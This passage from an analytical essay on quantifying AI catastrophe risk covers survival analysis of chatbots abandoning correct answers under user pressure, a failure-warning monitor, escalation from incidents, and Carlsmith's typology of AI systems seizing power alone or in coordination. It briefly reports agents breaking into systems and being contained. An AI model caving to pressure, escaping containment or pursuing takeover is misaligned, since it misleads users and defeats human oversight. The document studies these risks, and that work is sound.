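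The three simple curves suggest that the long horizon explains much of this result, because models that agree with the same forecasts have less room to differ over fifty years. But a shorter horizon would not fix another problem with his comparison. The forecasters were predicting extinction, while the models are about collapse, so he needed a conversion factor between the two. His estimate of that factor barely changed after the update because the data contained almost no information about it.

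An AI catastrophe is hard even to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes civilisational collapse as a large and lasting decline in the capacities that sustain global civilisation, but sets no numerical threshold. A collapse can last a long time and still be recoverable, so observers might disagree for decades about whether one was unrecoverable. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* reviewed 67 estimates and found no single best way to produce them.

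### Measuring the hazard of a wrong answer

Researchers can estimate hazard rates for AI failures that happen often. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied survival analysis to chatbots under pressure to change a correct answer. They tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. When a model answered correctly, they challenged it up to eight times, for example by asking whether it was sure, insulting it, claiming expert knowledge or suggesting a particular wrong answer. The data cover 36,951 turns.

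The event is a model's first wrong answer, and time is measured in turns. If a model answered correctly in all eight turns, the researchers knew only that it would have failed later, if at all. Survival analysis can use such incomplete records, which statisticians call censored. Because time is counted in whole turns, the hazard here is a probability, the chance that a model fails on a given turn after getting all the earlier ones right.

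Li and colleagues studied how changes in the user's messages affect the hazard. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distances between messages. Abrupt drift is the distance between one message and the next. Cumulative drift is the sum of those distances since the conversation began.

They compared three types of model:

- A Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each characteristic of the conversation. The factor has to be the same on every turn, an assumption called proportional hazards.
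- An accelerated failure time model makes each characteristic stretch or shrink the time until failure.
- A random survival forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees and assumes no particular formula.

All three were good at ranking conversations by how soon they would fail. Given two conversations, the best accelerated models identified the one that failed first 87 percent of the time, and the others 85 to 87 percent. The accelerated models were much better at predicting probabilities, with an average squared error of about 0.18 against 0.34 for the Cox models. However, one accelerated model had an error of exactly zero on the last turn, which is hard to believe when 52 of the 140 test conversations had still not failed, so the size of the advantage deserves some caution.

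Abrupt and cumulative drift had opposite effects. For GPT-4o, abrupt drift had a hazard ratio of about 4.7 in the Cox model, and in the accelerated failure time model it shortened the time to failure to about 15 percent of its baseline. Cumulative drift was associated with survival 1.4 to 2.6 times as long in every model. Li and colleagues suggest that language models adapt to a conversation that shifts gradually.

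A modeller might reply that they would be less sure of the second effect than of the first, because drift has more time to accumulate in a longer conversation.

The accelerated models use summaries of each whole conversation, and if these stop at the first wrong answer, some of the association would appear even without any adaptation. Li and colleagues also report a contrary result, which they do not reconcile with this association. They classed the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with nearly eight in the low-risk group.

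Tests rejected the proportional-hazards assumption for abrupt drift (p = 0.032 and 0.021 in the two Cox models) and, more clearly, for the terms that let drift affect each language model differently (p = 0.003). They did not reject it for cumulative drift or message length. The effect of a sudden change of subject therefore seems to vary from turn to turn, and no single multiplier describes it. The takeoff model similarly assumes that safeguards multiply every kind of hazard by e^(−S) at every level of capability, but nobody has data to test this.

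The estimates can still be used to warn of errors. Here S(t) is the chance of surviving to turn t, so the chance of failing within the next two turns is 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t), the same calculation as for two dated forecasts. A monitor based on this number warned of the error in 76 percent of the conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19 percent of those that did not. Li and colleagues tested the monitor only on past conversations, so they could not see whether acting on the warnings would have prevented any errors.

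### From incidents to catastrophe

A wrong answer after eight challenges is a long way from a catastrophe, and so are the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026. To get from one to the other, we need an escalation probability, q, the chance that an incident of a given kind grows into a catastrophe. If incidents happen at a rate of ν a year, then

λ = ν × q.

Researchers can count incidents to estimate ν, but no study has measured q. With 50 incidents a year, a q of one in a thousand gives a hazard of 0.05 a year, and a q of one in a million gives 0.00005.

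Counting more incidents does not tighten the limit on the hazard. If n incidents have happened and none has escalated, the zero-event bound limits q to about 3/n. Over T years, n is ν × T, so the limit on the hazard is ν × 3/(νT), and ν cancels to leave 3/T. For example, 200 incidents in four years, or 50 a year, would limit q to 0.015 and the hazard to 50 × 0.015, or 0.75 a year. Four years with no catastrophe already gave the same limit.

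For some dangers, such as terrorist attacks, there have been enough past events for analysts to fit a trend to their sizes and estimate how often a far larger one should happen. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that this would not work for AI because it has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. He adds that a trend would probably give a very low chance of extinction, and that it would describe current AI, while people worry about future systems and do not know how society will respond to them. Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, estimates a probability of 0.002 to 0.006 percent over a century for what he calls "normal" AI risks. He treats existential risks separately and considers them difficult to quantify.

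Forecasts imply a value for q. The institute's 2026 panel also estimated the chance that AI causes a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.97. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, the experts' cumulative hazard by 2050 is 0.010 if progress is slow and 0.051 if it is rapid. Dividing these hazards by 0.97 gives one to five catastrophes per hundred smaller events, or about 19 to 96 warnings per catastrophe in the earlier model of waiting for a warning.

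This is still a judgement, and it mixes very different events. The forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and a power grid failure caused by a software error may have no route to a global catastrophe. The value of q would also change over time. In the Hugging Face case, people eventually found and contained the agents, but we do not know how far the agents would or could have gone otherwise. If they stopped short because they lacked the ability, a similar incident with a stronger system could have a much higher q.

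## When is a single probability the better description?

A hazard rate suits a danger that arises independently each year, such as an asteroid impact. Some of the uncertainty about AI concerns conditions that persist from year to year. Nobody knows whether alignment is hard, but if it is hard in 2027, it will probably still be hard in 2035. The outcomes in different years are therefore not independent, and each year without a catastrophe is evidence about the risk in the others.

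### A fixed danger of unknown size

Suppose two observers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming year at 10 percent. The first believes that each year carries an independent 10 percent risk. The second believes that alignment is equally likely to be easy, with no yearly risk, or hard, with a yearly risk of 20 percent.

For the first observer, the risk is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent, over ten years and 96 percent over thirty. For the second, it is half of 1 − 0.8^10, or 45 percent, over ten years and 50 percent over thirty. The second observer's total can never exceed 50 percent, because that observer sees a 50 percent chance that there is no risk in any year.

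Their forecasts for the next year also move apart as time passes without a catastrophe.

| Years without a catastrophe | First observer's risk for the next year | Second observer's chance that alignment is hard | Second observer's risk for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 44% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 10% | 25% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |

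The second observer's figures come from counting worlds. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, alignment is hard in 500, and about 54 of those get through ten years. All 500 of the easy worlds do. The survivors therefore include 54 hard worlds out of 554, or just under 10 percent, and a 20 percent risk in a tenth of the worlds averages out at about 2 percent. (This assumes that survivors may treat their own survival as evidence, which philosophers dispute when the catastrophe is extinction.)

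Nobody made these worlds safer, and the risk in every hard world stays at 20 percent a year. The average hazard also fell in the race between correction and catastrophe, but some of those worlds did escape the danger. Someone who credited safeguards with the whole fall from 10 to 1.9 percent in this example would infer that S had grown by 1.6 in ten years, when it had not grown at all. A falling hazard is therefore not by itself evidence that safeguards work.

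Warning incidents could help distinguish the two explanations. If only hard worlds produce a certain kind of incident, a single one after ten quiet years would return the second observer's yearly risk to 20 percent. If safeguards had reduced the hazard in a world already known to be dangerous, the same incident would be much less surprising.

Statisticians call differences of this kind unobserved heterogeneity. In 1979 the demographers James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard called differences between people that death records do not show "frailty". The frailest tend to die first, so the death rate among survivors rises more slowly with age than any one person's risk.

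The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let Λ be a hazard that is constant in each world but unknown to the observer, and let E stand for the average over its possible values. The chance of surviving to time t is E(e^(−Λt)), and the average hazard among the surviving worlds is

m(t) = E(Λe^(−Λt)) / E(e^(−Λt)).

Differentiating this gives

dm/dt = −(variance of Λ among the worlds that survive to t).

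The hazard an observer should expect therefore falls as long as the true hazard is uncertain, and it falls fastest when the uncertainty is greatest. In the example, the variance starts at 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so the yearly risk drops by about one percentage point in the first year.

The total levels off at 50 percent only because the second observer allows for a world with no risk. A third observer might think the hazard could be any positive number, with small values more likely than large ones and an average of 0.10 a year. If the possible values follow an exponential distribution, the chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + 0.1t). The risk is then 50 percent over ten years, 75 percent over thirty and 91 percent over a century. Because it keeps rising towards 100 percent, this observer can't give a single probability without specifying a date.

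Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* considers another way that draws can fail to be independent, which is that disasters may cluster in time. A population that has not recovered from one disaster is more vulnerable to the next, and ecologists generally find that such clustering makes extinction more likely. Sandberg warns that an average survival curve may mislead in this case because it hides the worst outcomes. A reader's comment under the post describes the selection effect. If only some people are susceptible to a disease such as cancer, its hazard may rise with age and then fall once most of the susceptible people have died. The reader did not know whether anything similar applies to the survival of whole populations. For humanity as a whole, the selection effect applies to the set of worlds that an observer thinks possible.

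For the second observer, the chance that alignment is hard describes the risk almost completely, since the total risk is already 49.4 percent after twenty years. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates considers the probability that alignment turns out to be easy the best early way to distinguish low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. He would shift research effort towards estimating it and away from questions such as when AI will arrive.

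### Only one try

A single probability also fits the view that nearly all the danger lies in one transition. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold a view of this kind. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book's thesis is that people who build superhuman AI lose control of it by default.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces a passage from the book's online resources in which Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect no second chance. They divide AI development into a "Before", when AI systems could not yet kill everyone, and an "After", when they could if they preferred to. Researchers have to align the systems Before, and the alignment then has to hold After, in conditions unlike any in which researchers could safely test it. On this view, the risk depends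 on whether alignment survives the transition, and an extra year in either period adds little.

Failed takeover attempts by weaker systems might still serve as warnings. As the non-review acknowledges, an AI with a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects stronger rivals later. But its failure would not show how a system with a 95 percent chance of success would behave.

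Another essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that neither gradual progress nor many small attempts removes the problem. In 1940 the German army crossed the border one battalion after another and France could fight many separate battles, but France had no time to rebuild its defences once it had learned where they were weak. The essay also describes the end of the Viking 1 mission to Mars, whose lander NASA had built to accept software corrections by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and no further correction could reach the lander. In the race described earlier, a failure can therefore reduce the correction rate to zero.

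Carlsmith examines the idea in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) and concludes that it shows less than it seems to. If people never want a failure to happen, they have to avoid it on the first occasion and on every later one. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water could be poisoned, but nobody worries because the chance is tiny. People can also learn from AI failures short of catastrophe. And they sometimes get complicated things right the first time by practising in safer settings that are similar enough, as they did for the moon landing.

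The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn in safer settings. Carlsmith thinks the worry is most serious if AI systems actively work against attempts to discover their motives. *Irretrievability* cites the Mars Observer probe as a counterexample to the moon landing. NASA lost the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The engineers had experience with earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but fuel vapour had probably leaked and built up during eleven months in zero gravity, a condition that tests on Earth could not fully reproduce. These examples show that both success and failure are possible, but they do not provide a probability for AI.

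Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AI systems gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. He distinguishes four kinds of this advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would lead to disaster | Carlsmith's view of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system tries to take over, without help from others | Possible and worth working towards, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough |
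| Coordination | A group of systems agrees to take over together | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many systems seek power within a short time, without coordinating | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many systems seek power over a long time, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

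The unilateral and coordination cases come closest to a single crossing. Long-term correlation looks more like a series of incidents that occur at some rate, and the outcome depends on whether people correct each one before the next. If a second system escapes six months after the first, people may have regained full control in between, but they probably would not have if it escapes within a few days. In the short-term case, a war or a visible takeover attempt by one system could prompt many others to act at once, which would produce the bunching that Sandberg describes.

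Carlsmith points out that the first critical try may not be the last, since companies may go on to build even more powerful systems. If five successive systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of taking over, the total risk would be 41 percent. If one fact about the training method instead decided the outcome for all five, the total risk would be 10 percent, and getting through the first try would mean that the other four systems wouldn't take over either.

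### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the assumption that disaster would come as one abrupt, large-scale event that destroys humanity or ruins its prospects beyond recovery. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. Toby Ord, for example, defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event.

Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact. AI systems might spread misinformation, assist cyberattacks, extend mass surveillance and displace workers, and each could weaken institutions, markets or public trust. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed sets off failures that spread between systems and end in irreversible collapse.

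This is a hazard rate, λ = ν × q, in which the frequency of shocks (ν) may stay constant while the chance that each is fatal (q) rises. Suppose there is one serious shock a year, and the chance that it causes a collapse starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every five years. The risk of collapse is then 2 percent over ten years, 10 percent over twenty and 37 percent over thirty. A one-time correction probability fits this poorly, because correction doesn't succeed or fail on a single occasion. Repairing a damaged institution lowers q for every later shock, so earlier repairs protect against more shocks.

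Kasirzadeh argues that such a path is possible and neglected, but does not estimate how likely it is or say where the critical threshold for social harms would lie. A modeller would have to supply that threshold and the speed at which resilience declines.

The two distinctions also don't match exactly. Whether a catastrophe is decisive or accumulative depends on its causes, while the choice between a rate and a one-time probability depends on whether people face the same danger repeatedly. An asteroid impact would be decisive, yet it has a yearly rate. Slow erosion could depend on one fixed fact, such as how well democratic institutions withstand AI-generated propaganda. In that case, years of survival would again be partly evidence that the danger had always been small.

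### A transition as a jump in the hazard

The two forms can go into the same calculation. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* treats a transition as a hazard concentrated at one point in time. In mathematical terms this is a Dirac delta, a spike with no width but a definite area. If a fraction w of worlds survives the crossing, the survival curve drops to w times its previous value, so the cumulative hazard rises by −ln w. With H for the cumulative hazard from everything else,

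P = 1 − w × e^(−H).

For example, a transition with a 20 percent risk adds −ln 0.8, or 0.223, to the cumulative hazard. If people also face a steady hazard of 0.02 a year for ten years, the ten-year risk is 1 − 0.8 × e^(−0.2), or 34.5 percent, whenever in the decade the transition comes. The date does affect the risk over shorter periods. By the end of year five, the risk is 28 percent if the transition has already happened and 10 percent if it has not. An observer who considers all dates in the decade equally likely would estimate 19 percent.

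Sandberg notes that the date also affects the total risk if waiting changes the size of the jump, or if the transition changes the hazard that follows. Suppose that the crossing ends the steady hazard, and that safeguards growing by 0.2 a year shrink the jump by the usual factor of e^(−S). Crossing at once carries a 20 percent risk. Waiting for the first year takes about 0.040 off the jump and adds only 0.02 of exposure. The yearly reduction shrinks as safeguards accumulate, and after four years it is smaller than the added exposure. Crossing at that point carries a total risk of 16.5 percent, while waiting the full ten years raises it to 20.6 percent.

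Someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of a single crossing could therefore still use a hazard model for the years before the crossing, with the 20 percent as one of the model's inputs. Step hazard works the same way, except that it spreads the danger over many small gains in capability.

### Economic models with a one-time risk

Some economic models keep a one-time risk because their question concerns something else. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best level of safety spending. People have an income y, spend x of it on safety and consume the rest. At the end of a period of T years, the whole population dies with probability δ(x). They choose x to maximise

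u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u is the value of consumption during the period, V is the value of life afterwards and β discounts it for the wait. They should go on spending until the consumption they give up with one more dollar is worth as much as the reduction in risk it buys.

Jones lets spending eliminate only part of the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0e^(−αx).

Here δ0 is the risk with no spending, φ is the share that spending can remove and α is the effectiveness of spending. In the baseline case, δ0 is 1 percent, φ is one half and the period lasts ten years. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times yearly consumption per person, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.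 Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

Nobody has measured how well safety spending works, so Jones supplements the baseline with 10 million simulations that use randomly drawn values, including a δ0 between 0 and 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent across the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. The one-time form makes it easy to run such tests and see which unknowns matter most. A hazard model would also need to specify when each dollar is spent and how the risk changes over time.

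The length of the period matters in Jones's model mainly because it sets how many years people have to spend money on reducing the risk. The best share of GDP to spend each year is 16.9 percent if the risk comes after five years and 10.2 percent if it comes after twenty. Since all the risk comes at the end, money spent in the last year protects people as well as money spent in the first. If the same 1 percent risk were spread evenly over the ten years and protection built up steadily, the baseline spending would leave a risk of about 0.80 percent instead of 0.67 percent, because people would have little protection in the early years.

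Models of competition can also treat the danger as a single probability and use time only to describe the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" given that AGI arrives. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

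When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, reports Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. As an invented example, suppose winning safely is worth 10, a catastrophe is worth −30 to everyone, and the risk is 30 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average, while letting a rival win is worth −0.3 × 30 = −9.

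Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are fewer competitors than the critical number, they can also lower the risk of doom, because firms put more into safety as well, but beyond that number they raise it. A limit on computing power could therefore make a market with few competitors more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors reach this result without specifying how the hazard changes from month to month. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise assigns a probability of shared ruin to the race for AGI, and finds that players race as if the danger were absent, however large the catastrophe, because it would harm winners and losers equally.

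A continuing hazard allows firms to behave in ways that a one-time risk does not. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their development speed at every moment while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. They face a hazard only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and the hazard stays the same or grows as the gap between capability and threshold widens. In one pattern of behaviour, equally capable firms pause if the gap is small, which gives safety time to catch up, but race if it is large. Both firms may race even if safety progresses almost as fast as the maximum speed of development. To study such pauses, a modeller has to choose how the hazard varies with the gap and how fast safety progresses, neither of which anyone has measured.

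### The price of extra parameters

Every quantity added to a model needs a value, and a fitted value can look more certain than it is. Gan writes that the numbers in the three-company model "describe a scenario" and are not estimates of catastrophe risk. Yet the model sets the strength of the commercial contest at 0.075034, a value fitted to an assumed research share. The last digits come from the precision of the calculation, not from knowledge of real companies. The hazards of 0.0047 and 1.20 a month in Gan's takeoff model were also fitted to assumed values.

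Sandberg found the lessons of his own survival curves more qualitative than quantitative, and he did not think anyone knew enough to draw up a sensible mortality table for humanity. Froolow thought Carlsmith's simpler model was preferable in some respects to his own simulated race.

Uncertainty in the delay formula's four inputs builds up quickly. With a starting hazard of 0.02 a year, g = 0.3, s = 0.6 and a response in year three, the formula gives a 23 percent chance that a catastrophe ever happens. If the starting hazard and the delay could each be a third higher or lower, the chance ranges from 11 to 39 percent. If g and s could also be off by a third, it ranges from 6 to 100 percent. The upper end is 100 percent because g and s could then both be 0.4, in which case safeguards would only keep pace with capability.

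Carlsmith's six probabilities also gave a wide range, from about 1 to 40 percent. But a reader who disagrees with one of them can replace it and multiply again, whereas few people have any view on whether safeguards grow by 0.4 or 0.6 a year. A modeller with no evidence about those rates can leave them out and state the chance of correction directly, but then can't estimate how much risk a year's delay would add.
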